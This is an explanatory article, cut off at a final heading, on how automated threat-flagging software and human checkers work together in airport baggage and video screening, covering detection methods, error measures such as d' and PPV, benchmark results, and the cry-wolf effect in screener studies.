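# Human review of automatically flagged regions in security screening

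## How automatic flagging and human checking fit together

In security screening, automatic flagging software marks X-ray or camera images, or regions of them, that may contain a threat, so that a person or a second program can check them. Airports use it on cabin and hold baggage, while schools and other sites use it on video, mostly to look for guns. Each mark is called a flag, and anyone who reviews flagged material is a checker. At an airport, the checker is a screener, a trained and certified officer. Before such software, screeners inspected every image unaided.

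Airports use two main kinds of automatic flagging software. An explosives detection system for cabin baggage (EDSCB) marks regions whose material resembles explosives. An automated prohibited item detection system (APIDS) marks objects such as guns and knives, mainly by their shape. CASRA, a Swiss research centre for airport security, says that explosives detection is standard for hold baggage and increasingly common for cabin baggage, and that APIDS came later.

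### One bag

The scanner records a bag from one angle, from two, or as a computed tomography (CT) image that the screener can rotate in three dimensions. Software then scores regions of the image by how closely they resemble the threats it was built to find. It draws a frame, usually a red one, around any region that scores above a preset threshold. The screener sees no mark on the other regions, whether they scored just below the threshold or close to zero.

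A frame can also appear because an item in the bag prevents the machine from detecting explosive. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2023/566* (2023) requires an explosives detector to raise an alarm in this case, as well as when it detects explosive.

Next the screener searches the image and decides whether to clear the bag. Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues (2025) reproduced this step in a simulator in *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems*. Professional screeners had 15 seconds per bag to look at the image, with or without a red frame, and click "OK" or "NOT OK". At a real checkpoint, a rejected bag goes to secondary search, where another screener tests it for traces of explosive or opens it.

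Only the secondary search establishes what the bag held, and staff learn from it within minutes if the frame was wrong. When a screener passes a bag with a threat in it, the bag leaves with its owner, and in most cases nobody at the airport ever finds out. Almost all the errors a checkpoint learns about are therefore false alarms.

### One camera frame

Video screening follows similar steps but involves far more material. A camera that delivers ten frames a second produces 864,000 in a day, and no one watches them all. The software searches the frames for objects it can classify, such as pistols, and scores each candidate. When a score passes the threshold, often over several frames in a row, the system sends an operator a still or short clip with a box drawn around the object. The operator, who may be in the same building or in a monitoring centre in another city, either dismisses the alert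 or confirms it and then warns the site's staff or calls the police.

If a screener wrongly rejects a bag, a colleague opens it and the passenger loses a few minutes. No such search follows when an operator wrongly confirms a gun, so the next people to examine the object may be police officers who arrive expecting a gun.

### Counting hits and errors

Suppose 20 of 1,000 bags contain a threat, and a detector flags 80% of the threats and 10% of the harmless bags. The counts are invented, but the rates are realistic. Using figures from 2018, Huegli and colleagues report that two-view explosives detectors flag 75–90% of threats and 6–20% of harmless bags.

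| | Threat in the bag | Harmless bag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software flags it | 16 hits | 98 false alarms | 114 |
| Software does not flag it | 4 misses | 882 correct rejections | 886 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The hit rate is the share of threats that the detector finds, 16 of 20, or 80%. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless bags that it wrongly flags, 98 of 980, or 10%. Prevalence is the share of all bags that contain a threat, here 2%, which is much higher than any airport should expect for bombs. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flags that are correct, 16 of 114, or 14%. The detector classifies about 90% of the bags correctly, but about six of every seven flags that reach the screener are wrong.

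The same terms apply to a person, or to a person and a machine together, so a hit rate means little unless the reader knows whose it is. The rate also depends on which threats were counted. An EDSCB is designed to detect explosives, so it still meets its specification if it leaves a knife unmarked. But if the screener then passes the bag, the checkpoint has missed a threat.

Sensitivity is how well a detector separates threats from harmless items, whatever its readiness to raise an alarm. The usual measure is d' (read "d prime"):

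d' = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations. For the detector in the table, z(0.80) is 0.84 and z(0.10) is −1.28, so d' is 2.12. Scores for harmless bags and scores for bags with threats form two overlapping distributions, and d' is the distance between their centres, which is zero for a detector that guesses.

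### Moving the threshold

Because the heaps overlap, no threshold separates all the threats from all the harmless bags. Lowering it catches more threats but also stops more harmless bags, and raising it does the reverse. A machine at the low end of the 2018 ranges (flagging 75% of threats and 6% of harmless bags) and one at the high end (90% and 20%) would have almost the same sensitivity, with d' values of 2.2 and 2.1. But over the 1,000 bags, the second would find 18 threats instead of 15 and flag 196 harmless bags instead of 59. Huegli and colleagues note that designers usually accept the extra false alarms because their priority is to detect more threats.

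Human screeners also have a threshold for judging a bag suspicious, and instructions can change it. Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger (2019), in *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*, asked 31 professional screeners to judge some blocks of images as they would at work, and in other blocks to pass a bag only if they could recognise every object in it as harmless. The analysis excludes ten screeners who hardly changed their behaviour. Among the other 21, the hit rate rose from 79% to 90% for items they knew from training and from 58% to 71% for unfamiliar items, while the false alarm rate rose from 9% to 25%. For the 1,000 bags in the table, screeners following the stricter instruction would find about two more familiar threats and send 157 more harmless bags to search. The line would also move more slowly, because the average time for a correct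 decision on a harmless bag rose from 6.8 to 11.2 seconds.

The screeners found more threats because they needed less suspicion to reject a bag, not because they looked in more places. Eye tracking showed that their gaze landed on the threat about as often under either instruction (71% and 74% of images for familiar items, a difference within chance).

The experiment also exposed a flaw in d'. A pure shift of threshold should leave sensitivity where it was, but d' for familiar items fell from 2.25 to 2.01, as if the screeners had become worse at the job. The likely reason is that threats vary in difficulty, so their heap is wider than the heap of harmless bags, whereas d' assumes equal widths. Sterchi and colleagues recommend reporting a second measure beside it:

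d_a = √(2 / (1 + s²)) × [z(hit rate) − s × z(false alarm rate)]

The factor s is the width of the harmless distribution divided by the width of the threat distribution. With s at 0.6, the sensitivity estimate hardly changed between the two instructions (2.03 and 2.08). If a study reports a small drop in d' after checkers became more suspicious, the drop may therefore reflect only that suspicion, so the hit rate and false alarm rate are worth checking too.

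### Four ways to divide the work

The same detector can sit in quite different arrangements, which vary in what the checker sees and may decide:

1. Marks on a full image: the checker sees every image, framed or not, and may clear or reject any bag.
2. Automated decision: every flagged bag goes to secondary search, and the checker may reject further bags but cannot clear a flagged one.
3. Image on alarm only: the checker sees flagged images alone, and may clear or reject those.
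4. A second algorithm checks the first: the checker sees the flags that the second program has left standing, and may decide only about those.

In the first arrangement, the screener inspects the images of all 1,000 bags, 114 of which have a frame. The screener can catch the four threats that the software missed and spare many of the 98 harmless flagged bags a search. But the screener can also mistake the threat in one of the 16 correct frames for something harmless and let the bag go. Clearing a flag by looking at the image, without opening the bag, is called on-screen alarm resolution.

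Automated decision removes that last risk because all 16 correctly flagged bags reach the search table, along with all 98 harmless ones. Hättenschwiler, Sterchi and colleagues (2018) concluded in *Automation in airport security X-ray screening of cabin baggage* that airports should consider automated decision in place of on-screen alarm resolution. But according to Huegli and colleagues, some countries keep on-screen resolution because false alarm rates of 6–20% slow a checkpoint down.

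Under image on alarm only, the screener looks at 114 images instead of 1,000. This saves a lot of labour, but any threat the software misses, including the four here, passes unseen. Most video systems work this way by necessity. The arrangement is newer at airports, and the US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) was still demonstrating it at Nashville in June 2026, according to SeeTrue (2026), which supplied the software.

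A second algorithm that can only cancel flags has a similar limit. It can never raise the hit rate, because it never receives the bags that the first program let through. Suppose it removes 60 of the 98 false alarms and one of the 16 hits. PPV doubles from 14% to 28%, which makes the checker's work much less discouraging, but the hit rate falls from 80% to 75%.

A single checkpoint may combine several of these. Under the 2023 text of the EU rules, bags that set off an explosives detector must go through an additional screening method, which amounts to automated decision. If the detector was installed before July 2023 and is used without APIDS, the screener may resolve the alarm instead, unless the identity of the article is unclear. APIDS alarms need only be resolved to the screener's satisfaction. When a bag passes through an explosives detector, the European Commission requires either a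 screener to view the image or APIDS to analyse it, and this choice allows "image on alarm only" screening in Europe.

### Frankfurt, Maastricht and the official lists

Frankfurt has the largest deployment in Europe that an airport operator has described. Fraport, which runs the airport, announced in *AI for Monitoring Aviation Security* that APIDS was in regular operation on more than 50 CT scanners across all terminals, after a test phase with the German Federal Police. Passenger Terminal Today dates the statement to 22 January 2026. The software marks prohibited items, and security staff on site make the final decision. That fits the first arrangement, although Fraport does not specify whether screeners still view images that the software leaves unmarked. Fraport claims that checks are more precise and efficient but gives no hit rate or false alarm rate.

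On 1 July 2026, Maastricht Aachen Airport began using a new CT scanner for hold baggage, made by Smiths Detection, that can handle more than 1,800 bags an hour. International Airport Review describes a trainable AI layer on top of the basic detection algorithms, which the operator can adapt to new materials and packaging without new hardware. The published descriptions mention that this layer adds detection, but not that it checks the basic algorithms' alarms and cancels any. Passenger Terminal Today attributes the promise of fewer false alarms to the companies involved, again without figures. Each round of training also changes the detector, so error rates from an earlier test may no longer apply to the machine in use.

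SeeTrue (2026) announced in July that several U.S. airports serving World Cup host cities had installed its software and that the TSA had certified the software for one model of CT scanner.

The European Civil Aviation Conference (ECAC), an intergovernmental body, runs common tests of security equipment. ECAC's *Common Evaluation Process (CEP) of security equipment* states that its evaluation is neither an approval nor a certification, and that both remain with national authorities. Press reports nevertheless often call European systems "ECAC certified". ECAC's public list of 28 July 2026 (ECAC, 2026) shows APIDS from two developers, SeeTrue and Smiths Detection, both at Standard 1. It includes scanners, software versions and approved trays, but no error rates. Public documents therefore show that the systems are in use and have passed a test, but not how often they are wrong.

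Error rates come from experiments, many of them by a single Swiss research group around Adrian Schwaninger, who co-authored all three studies above. These give at least a rough idea of how screeners and detectors perform separately. In a second experiment by Sterchi and colleagues, 122 screeners without any software support found 70% of the prohibited items and rejected 7% of the harmless bags. The explosives detectors of 2018 found 75–90% of their threats and flagged 6–20% of harmless bags. The figures are not directly comparable, because the screeners had to find guns and knives as well as bombs, none of the items came from their training system, and half of the test bags contained a prohibited item. Still, both screeners and detectors miss many threats, and if they miss different ones, together they could miss few. If a frame draws the screener's eye away from a knife at the other end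 of the bag, or if the absence of a frame reassures him, the gain shrinks and may turn into a loss. The question is therefore whether screeners and detectors together find more threats than either would alone for the same number of needless searches, and which threats they find less often.

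## How software picks out regions, and why it misses some threats

The threats a detector misses depend on what it measures. Explosives detectors detect threats by their material, while APIDS and gun detection software detect them by their shape. Anomaly detection software scores how much an image differs from what is normal for that place.

### Estimating the material

An X-ray beam weakens as it passes through a bag. If it enters a material with intensity I₀, it leaves with intensity

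I = I₀ × e^(−μx)

Here x is the thickness of the material and μ is its attenuation coefficient, which measures how strongly each centimetre weakens the beam. A single reading gives only the product μx, so a thin sheet of metal and a thick block of plastic can look equally dark.

Scanners avoid this problem by measuring at two energies. Hossain, Mahin and colleagues (2026) explain in *CRaFT-XDet* that attenuation at the lower energy depends mostly on atomic number and rises with about its fourth power. At the higher energy, it depends mostly on density. For each point in the image, the software takes the logarithm of I₀/I at both energies, which gives two values of μx, and divides the low-energy value by the high-energy one to cancel out the thickness. If a sheet lets through 50% of the low-energy beam and 60% of the high-energy beam, the logarithms are 0.69 and 0.51, and their ratio is 1.36.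 A sheet of the same material twice as thick lets through 25% and 36%, and the ratio is still 1.36.

The software uses these readings to estimate an effective atomic number, the atomic number of a single element that would absorb X-rays in the same way. *Towards Automatic Threat Detection*, a survey of the field by Akcay and Breckon (2020), describes how a look-up table turns this number and the intensity into the false colours that screeners see. An explosives detector compares its estimates with stored ranges for explosives, which are secret in real machines, and frames a region if enough neighbouring points fall within those ranges.

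The software raises false alarms when harmless goods give readings inside the ranges it flags. Adjusting the threshold cannot separate two materials that give the same reading. That takes a different kind of measurement, such as the trace test at secondary search. The software misses threats whose readings fall outside those ranges, including every weapon that is not an explosive.

Overlap causes both kinds of error. When two objects lie in the path of one beam, their values of μx add up, as Wen, Gao and colleagues (2026) point out in *OneFocus*. If the first sheet described above lies behind a second material that lets through 20% and 40% of the two beams (a ratio of 1.76), together they let through 10% and 24%. The combined ratio is 1.61, which matches neither material's. Computed tomography reduces the problem because it reconstructs the bag in slices, so most objects get their own readings.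 But Cani, Diou and colleagues (2025) write in *Illicit object detection in X-ray imaging using deep learning techniques* that most scanners in use still produce flat images. If an object absorbs nearly the whole beam, the scanner gets no usable reading, and the EU rules require an alarm.

### Recognising the shape

An object detector learns from images in which people have drawn a box around every gun, knife or bottle and labelled the object. During training, the network proposes boxes, and an optimisation procedure adjusts the network so that its boxes match the drawn ones. In use, the detector outputs a list of candidates, each with box coordinates, a class name and a confidence score between 0 and 1. The software discards candidates below the confidence threshold and keeps one box where several cover the same object. The remaining boxes appear on the screener's image or in the operator's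 video clip.

The confidence score mainly ranks the candidate boxes. A score of 0.9 should not be taken to mean that nine out of ten such boxes are correct unless someone has checked this on bags like those at the checkpoint.

Harmless objects with an outline similar to a weapon's cause false alarms. In camera footage, a phone or an umbrella held at a certain angle may look enough like a gun to be flagged. In a flat X-ray image, two harmless objects may overlap and form a suspicious shape. A view from another angle can settle such cases, and *Can a Second-View Image Be a Language?* (2025) proposes a model that uses a second view of a bag to check the first.

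Many misses involve objects that were absent from the training data. A detector trained on twelve classes of object will either draw no box around an object from a thirteenth class or label it as one of the twelve. Even a familiar class can be hard to detect in unfamiliar surroundings. When Cani and colleagues tested ten detectors on public collections of X-ray images, guns were among the easiest objects to find in SIXray, a collection from subway stations, and among the hardest in PIDray, which includes deliberately hidden items. The reverse was true of wrenches. The detectors generally did better on dense metal objects than on objects that absorb little X-ray radiation. A claim that a detector "finds guns" should therefore describe the bags it was tested on.

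More varied training data would help, but operators rarely release real images. According to FedScoop's *DHS taps dataset of baggage images to improve TSA scans*, the US Department of Homeland Security therefore commissioned 250 synthetic X-ray images for developers, hoping to reduce false alarms. Wen and colleagues made 3,000 synthetic images by adding the attenuation of a prohibited object to that of a packed bag, as happens in a real scan. When they used these images in both stages of training, their model answered 72.8% of test questions about X-ray images correctly, up from 64.7%. Synthetic images can show known objects in new surroundings, but they include only objects that their makers thought of.

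### Scoring departure from the normal

Anomaly detection is meant to avoid this dependence on a list of objects. In the reconstruction method, a network trains only on normal images. Its encoder compresses each image into a short code, and its decoder rebuilds the image from that code. Because of this training, the network should rebuild ordinary regions well and strange ones badly. The difference between the original and the rebuilt image is the anomaly score, and the software marks the region where the difference is largest. Hassan, Shafay and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-Transfer Learning Driven Tensor-Shot Detector for the Autonomous Localization and Recognition*, trace the idea in baggage screening to GANomaly, a model that also encodes the rebuilt image so that the two codes can be compared as well as the two images.

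For video, the network can instead predict the next frame from the previous ones. The score is then the difference between the predicted frame and the real one.

Weakly supervised ranking does use examples of trouble, but only with coarse labels. Someone marks each training video as containing an anomaly or not, without saying when it happens. The software cuts the videos into segments, scores every segment, and compares one video of each kind:

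loss = max(0, 1 − highest score in the anomalous video + highest score in the normal video)

Training reduces this loss by raising the top segment score in the anomalous video above the top segment score in the normal one. If those scores are 0.7 and 0.4, the loss is 0.7, and it reaches zero only when they are 1 and 0. The method saves a great deal of labelling, but the network can learn the wrong pattern. For example, it may score crowds highly if most of the anomalous videos happen to show them.

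Whatever the method, the output is a series of scores. Here are invented scores for a camera in a school corridor, with one frame per second:

| Second | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.44 | 0.71 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.52 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.09 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the software flags seconds 6 to 9. It adds two seconds on either side for context and sends the guard a clip of seconds 4 to 11, which shows a caretaker carrying a ladder. With a threshold of 0.85, the software would not have sent this clip, but it would also have missed any real incident that scored no higher than the ladder.

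The ladder is a typical false alarm because it is rare and harmless. The first snow of the winter or a knock to the camera can also cause false alarms, and a model trained on one camera may score almost everything on another as unusual. The typical miss is a threat that looks ordinary, such as a person who hides a weapon and walks like everyone else. Reconstruction can also miss a threat because a network that rebuilds images too well may rebuild the threat, leaving little difference between the original image and the rebuilt one.

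### Results on public benchmarks

Researchers usually compare object detectors by mean average precision (mAP). To calculate it, they first count a detector's box as correct if it overlaps the hand-drawn box enough, which usually means that the area they share is at least half of the total area the two cover. If both boxes are 100 pixels square, a sideways error of 30 pixels gives 54% and passes, while an error of 40 pixels gives 43% and fails.

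Evaluators then rank all the boxes by confidence and lower the threshold step by step, recording the recall (the hit rate, counted per object) and the precision (the PPV of the boxes so far) at each step. Average precision is the area under the curve of precision against recall. mAP50 is the mean of average precision over all classes, with a required overlap of 0.5, and it equals 1 for a perfect detector.

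Cani and colleagues trained and tested their ten detectors under the same conditions on six datasets:

| Dataset | Images | mAP50, lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|
| OPIXray | Mostly knives, at several levels of overlap | 0.79–0.93 |
| SIXray | Bags from subway stations | 0.83–0.91 |
| PIDray | Bags from airports, subways and railways, some with hidden items | 0.78–0.90 |
| HiXray | Everyday objects in bags from an airport | 0.81–0.86 |
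| CLCXray | Blades and drink containers, in real and simulated bags | 0.71–0.77 |
| EDS | Bags packed by the researchers, with training on one scanner and testing on another | 0.42–0.65 |

Detectors have improved since 2020, when Akcay and Breckon listed a score of 0.44 for SIXray, although the newer tests use corrected labels and a different selection of images. But not every published improvement holds up. Three add-on modules designed for X-ray images each lowered the score of YOLOv8, a modern general-purpose detector, on all six datasets.

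The low scores on EDS suggest that detectors lose accuracy on an unfamiliar scanner, but they don't prove it, because EDS contains different objects and the comparison includes no test on the training scanner. A comparison within EDS is better evidence. The strongest detector, Co-DETR, scored 0.70 on images from the second scanner after training on the third, but only 0.56 after training on the first. The test images were the same, so the difference must come from the training set. In 2020, Hassan and colleagues complained that existing systems needed a large training set for each type of scanner, and five years later a buyer still has good reason to ask which scanner produced the test results.

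Co-DETR is also slow. It took 187 milliseconds per image on the researchers' graphics card, compared with 7.5 milliseconds for YOLOv8. That delay hardly matters for a bag on a belt, but on the same hardware Co-DETR could not keep up with a single camera that delivers ten frames a second.

### Why a score does not give the alarms per day

An airport cannot use mAP to predict how many needless searches to expect, because the score averages over all thresholds and a checkpoint runs at only one. A bigger problem is that the test images include few or no harmless bags. Every image in PIDray's test set contains at least one prohibited item. The original SIXray collection had more than a million images, most of them of harmless bags, but the version that Cani and colleagues used keeps only 11,401, essentially those with prohibited objects.

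Suppose a detector has been tested only on images that contain prohibited objects, and at a given threshold it finds 90% of the objects with a precision of 90%. On 1,000 test images with one object each, it draws 900 correct boxes and 100 false ones. This test doesn't measure how many false boxes it would draw on 1,000 harmless bags, which could be 30, 100 or 300. Because real threats are rare, nearly all its boxes at a checkpoint would be false, even though its precision in testing was 90%.

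Anomaly detectors are usually scored differently, by the area under the curve (AUC). The curve plots the hit rate against the false alarm rate as the threshold moves, and the area equals the probability that a random anomalous item scores higher than a random normal one. Tests for AUC include normal items, but the score still covers every threshold. Akcay and Breckon list an AUC of 0.94 for anomaly detection on small patches of X-ray images, with guns, gun parts and knives as the anomalies. If the scores follow two normal distributions of equal width, this corresponds to a d' of 2.2. The software could then find 75% of the anomalous patches at a false alarm rate of 6%, like the explosives detectors of 2018.

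But that rate is per patch, and a bag has many patches. A harmless bag with 100 patches would get an average of six false marks.

In video, several flagged frames may belong to one alert. At one frame per second, a camera produces 86,400 frames a day. If one normal frame in a thousand exceeds the threshold, the software flags about 86 normal frames a day. The guard receives about 86 clips a day from that camera if those frames occur singly, but only about nine if they come in runs of ten. The AUC would be the same in both cases, so to predict the workload, a buyer needs the number of false alerts per camera per day at the chosen threshold, measured on ordinary footage from similar cameras.

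### Vision-language models as detectors and verifiers

A vision-language model takes an image and a written question and answers in text. It could in principle look for an object that nobody drew boxes around in training images, which would remove the main weakness of object detectors. So far, these models have been better at answering questions than at locating objects. OneFocus, the model that Wen and colleagues built for X-ray images, reached a mAP50 of only 0.19 on PIDray and 0.32 on their own dataset. When they lowered the required overlap with the true box from 0.5 to 0.25, the scores rose to 0.31 and 0.52, so some of the failures were boxes in roughly the right place. They concede that such models are weak at precise localisation and often confuse overlapping objects.

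The 0.19 is not directly comparable with the 0.90 that YOLOv8 achieved on PIDray, because Wen and colleagues were testing how well models transfer to unfamiliar data. In their test, a later version of YOLO scored only 0.09. Conventional detectors thus do very well on the kind of data they were trained on, but their scores fall much more than OneFocus's on unfamiliar data. Vision-language models also depend on their training data. *STING-BEE* (2025) introduced an earlier X-ray model and a dataset, STCray. Wen and colleagues found that this model scored 46.5 out of 100 for localisation on STCray after training on that dataset, and 38.8 after training on theirs. All these models are small by the standards of 2026, so larger ones may do better.

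In video, researchers more often use a vision-language model as a second stage. A fast detector searches all the footage, and the slower model examines only what the detector flags as suspicious. In *Cerberus* (2025), the first stage keeps more than 95% of the suspicious frames but also many normal ones. A vision-language model then describes each remaining frame in words, and another program compares the description with rules about what is normal at that place. *Federated Binary Gating with Server-Side Vision-Language Inference for Surveillance Anomaly Classification* (2026) puts the first stage next to the camera, so only selected videos go to the server.

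The form of the second model's answer affects the error rates. *Benchmarking Compact VLMs for Clip-Level Surveillance Anomaly Detection Under Weak Supervision* (2026) includes a prompt instructing the model to answer 1 if a video shows "any deviant, abnormal or criminal behavior" and 0 if it does not. A single digit leaves no threshold to adjust, and the word "abnormal" would also cover the caretaker's ladder. *Parser-Free VLM Verification for Federated Weakly Supervised Video Anomaly Detection* (2026) instead uses the probabilities that the model assigns to its possible answers to produce a graded score, so an operator can also trade false alarms against misses at this stage.

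A verifier is useful only if it can reject a plausible but wrong suggestion. Wen and colleagues included questions with deliberately misleading options, such as one asking whether a bag contains any laptops. OneFocus answered 69.7% of them correctly. LLaVA-1.5, an older general-purpose model with no X-ray training, did almost as well at 68.9%, and the other three models scored between 50% and 55%. A filter with OneFocus's accuracy would cancel many false alarms, but also some true ones.

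The same caution applies to the 95% in *Cerberus*, which is a share of frames. If the missing 5% are scattered through many incidents, the guard may still see part of each one. If they include every frame of a few short incidents, those incidents never reach the second model.

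## False alarms, and why checkers come to dismiss true alarms

After enough secondary searches, screeners learn that most alarms are false. The share of false alarms depends on both how rare threats are and how accurate the detector is.

### From error rates to PPV

Suppose a detector scans N bags. Write p for the prevalence of threats, H for the hit rate and F for the false alarm rate. Then N × p bags contain a threat, and the detector flags N × p × H of them. Of the N × (1 − p) harmless bags, it flags N × (1 − p) × F. Dividing the correct flags by all flags gives the PPV, and N cancels out:

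PPV = pH / (pH + (1 − p)F)

The detector that Huegli and colleagues simulated in 2025 had a hit rate of 75% and a false alarm rate of 7%. If 3% of bags contain explosives, about one alarm in four is true (PPV = 0.0225 / (0.0225 + 0.0679) = 25%). If one bag in 100,000 contains explosives, about one alarm in 9,300 is true.

| Share of bags with explosives | True alarms per million bags | False alarms per million bags | PPV |
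|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 90,000 | 61,600 | 59% |
| 3% | 22,500 | 67,900 | 25% |
| 1% | 7,500 | 69,300 | 10% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 7.5 | 70,000 | 0.01% |

The detector is the same in every row. The number of false alarms hardly changes, while the true ones almost disappear.

The top row uses the prevalence of explosives in the 2025 experiment, but prevalence at checkpoints is closer to that in the third row. According to CASRA's newsletter *Science & Security* (2021), about 1–2% of the images that screeners see contain explosives, and nearly all of those explosives are simulated. The simulated ones come from covert tests and from threat image projection (TIP), which inserts stored images of threats into real bag images. If the detector flags these test items as reliably as real explosives, screeners experience a PPV of 10–18%. For real bombs alone, the PPV is probably even lower than in the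 last row.

A flag is informative at any prevalence because it multiplies the odds of a threat by H/F, which is 10.7 for this detector. With one threat in 100,000 bags, a flagged bag has a one in 9,300 chance of containing explosives, compared with one in 372,000 for an unflagged bag. The negative predictive value (NPV) is the share of unflagged bags that are harmless. As threats become rarer, NPV rises and PPV falls.

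### Compliance and the cry-wolf effect

Compliance means acting as if a threat is present when the software flags one. Huegli and colleagues measure it as the share of flagged images that a screener rejects, whether or not the flag is correct. Researchers often treat compliance as a sign of trust in the software, although it does not always closely match the trust people report.

Higher compliance is not always better. A perfect screener would reject every correctly flagged bag and clear the other flagged bags, so their compliance would equal the PPV, which is 25% in the second row of the table. A screener who rejected a random quarter of the flagged bags would have the same compliance but would let three-quarters of the flagged threats through. To tell the two screeners apart, researchers have to count responses to true and false alarms separately.

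In the cry-wolf effect, people dismiss true alarms after many false ones. It can begin as hesitation. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, cite a 1995 experiment in which people mostly reacted quickly when at least 39% of alarms were true, but slowly when 25% were.

### What 122 screeners did

*Automation reliability, human–machine system performance, and operator compliance* (Hügli, Merks and Schwaninger, 2020) provides the most direct evidence on professional screeners. (The first author's name is spelled Huegli in the 2025 experiment.) Hättenschwiler and colleagues had already found a strong cry-wolf effect with detectors that use a single view of the bag. Aviation authorities wanted to know whether it also occurred with multi-view machines, which are more common in airports.

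The researchers tested 122 screeners on a simulator that showed each bag from two angles. The screeners had to find guns, knives, complete bombs, and bare explosives (without the other parts of a bomb). Trained screeners usually recognise complete bombs, but even experienced ones have trouble with bare explosives. Red frames marked possible explosives only, and the screener could clear or reject any bag.

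The simulated detector had three settings. The d' values below follow from the hit and false alarm rates.

| Setting | Hit rate | False alarm rate | d' | PPV | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State of the art | 86% | 20% | 1.9 | .3 | 28% |
| Low false alarm rate | 60% | 5% | 1.9 | .5 | 48% |
| Risk-based | 21% | 5% | 0.8 | .3 | 32% |

The state-of-the-art setting imitated machines then in use. The low-false-alarm setting had the same sensitivity but a higher threshold. The risk-based setting simulated a state-of-the-art detector that an airport switches on for only a quarter of bags, depending on the passenger and the flight.

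Accuracy, the share of all bags that a detector classifies correctly, is a poor guide for a buyer. The PPVs imply that explosives were present in roughly 9% of the images. At that prevalence, the risk-based setting, which misses four out of five explosives, classifies about 88% of bags correctly, compared with about 81% for the state-of-the-art setting. Hügli and colleagues recommend judging a detector by d' and PPV instead.

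Screeners detected complete bombs well and confidently without help, so the frames added little. Together, screeners and software found 79–88% of these bombs, far more than the software found alone in the two settings with lower hit rates.

Unaided screeners found fewer bare explosives and felt less confident about them. The two detector settings with a d' of 1.9 helped a great deal, yet screeners who worked with the state-of-the-art setting still ignored about half of its true alarms on bare explosives. Out of 100 bare explosives, the detector would flag 86, and the screeners would clear about 43 of those. Even if they found all 14 that the detector missed, they would stop only 57, whereas a rule to search every flagged bag would stop at least 86. Screeners using the low-false-alarm setting also found fewer bare explosives than the detector flagged.

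The screeners cleared most of the false alarms in the state-of-the-art setting, which prevented many needless searches. The combined false alarm rate was similar in all three settings and only slightly above the rate without software. Screeners also sent correctly flagged bags for a search more often than wrongly flagged ones, so they were not ignoring alarms at random.

CASRA attributes the ignored alarms to a strong cry-wolf effect caused by the low PPV. The compliance figures fit this explanation, but part of their rise from 28% to 48% may simply reflect the larger share of correct alarms at the higher PPV. A screener who always rejects 70% of correctly flagged bags and 10% of wrongly flagged ones would show 28% compliance at a PPV of .3 and 40% at a PPV of .5. The observed rise is larger, which suggests some loss of trust at the lower PPV. The other likely cause is difficulty, since a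 screener who cannot recognise the material inside the frame may clear the bag even without a history of false alarms.

Screeners have even less reason to trust a frame in ordinary work than in this experiment. With explosives in 1–2% of images, the PPV of the state-of-the-art setting would be 4–8% instead of 30%, and that of the low-false-alarm setting 11–20% instead of 50%. If screeners comply less when PPV is lower, they may dismiss a larger share of true alarms at a real checkpoint than in the simulator, unless the higher stakes make them more careful.

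### When dismissing an alarm is an error

Whether a screener should dismiss an alarm depends on what each mistake costs. Clearing a flagged bag costs nothing if the bag is harmless, but if it contains a threat, the airport bears the cost of a miss. Searching the bag wastes the cost of a search if it is harmless. A search is therefore worthwhile when

PPV × cost of a miss > (1 − PPV) × cost of a search

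At a PPV of .25, searching a flagged bag is worthwhile if a miss is worse than three needless searches. When one alarm in 9,300 is true, a miss has to be worse than about 9,300 needless searches, which would take 775 hours at five minutes each. A bomb on an aircraft is far worse than that, so a screener who knows only that the software has flagged a bag should have it searched, even if the last several thousand alarms were false.

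But a screener also sees the image. Suppose the flagged object looks like an ordinary block of cheese, and this appearance is 20 times as common among false alarms as among true ones. The chance of a threat then falls from one in 9,300 to about one in 187,000. The chance for an unflagged bag is about half that, one in 372,000, and the checkpoint lets those bags through without a search, so clearing the flagged bag would be about as reasonable.

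The case for on-screen alarm resolution therefore depends on how well screeners can tell true alarms from false ones using the image. They can do this fairly well for complete bombs, but the image of a bare explosive often contains little that would help them decide. Their dismissals of alarms for bare explosives are therefore much harder to defend.

Screeners themselves have an incentive to dismiss alarms, because every needless search immediately holds up the queue, while hardly anyone finds out about a miss.

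Joachim Meyer, an engineering psychologist, argued in 2004 that compliance should depend on PPV alone, and that NPV should govern reliance, which is acting as if no threat is present when the software raises no alarm. Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler restate the argument in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance* (2012). Once an alarm has sounded, the checker needs to consider how often alarms are right, and the detector's accuracy when it raises no alarm is irrelevant. With fixed costs, the rule above also implies that a checker with no other information should act on every alarm if PPV is above a certain threshold and on none if it is below.

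People often don't respond to alarms in the best way. In the first of four experiments by Manzey and colleagues, 56 students monitored a simulated chemical plant while doing mental arithmetic. An alarm system with a hit rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 40% warned them of faulty products, and they could not check its alarms. The researchers varied the share of faulty products so that the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of alarms that were correct, ranged from .1 to .9. Students lost the same number of points for a miss as for a false alarm, so the best policy was to ignore every alarm when the PPV was below .5 and obey every alarm when it was above .5.

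Most participants obeyed nearly every alarm when the PPV was above .5. Among the 35 with a PPV of .5 or less, 16 ignored more than 90% of the alarms, 16 obeyed some and ignored others, and three obeyed nearly all. Obeying only some alarms is a poor strategy for anyone who cannot tell true alarms from false ones. At a PPV of .3, someone who obeys a random 30% of alarms is right 58% of the time (0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7), compared with 70% for someone who ignores them all. Psychologists call obeying alarms at a rate close to the PPV probability matching. The airport screeners' compliance was also close to the PPV in every setting, but that alone does not show that they were matching, because they could tell some true alarms from false ones.

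Ignoring alarms also left the students more time for the arithmetic. The experiment supports the view that cry-wolf behaviour can be rational under the worker's scoring system and still be dangerous. Manzey and colleagues concede that it is not the right choice for safety when a miss does far more harm than a false alarm.

### Are false alarms worse than misses?

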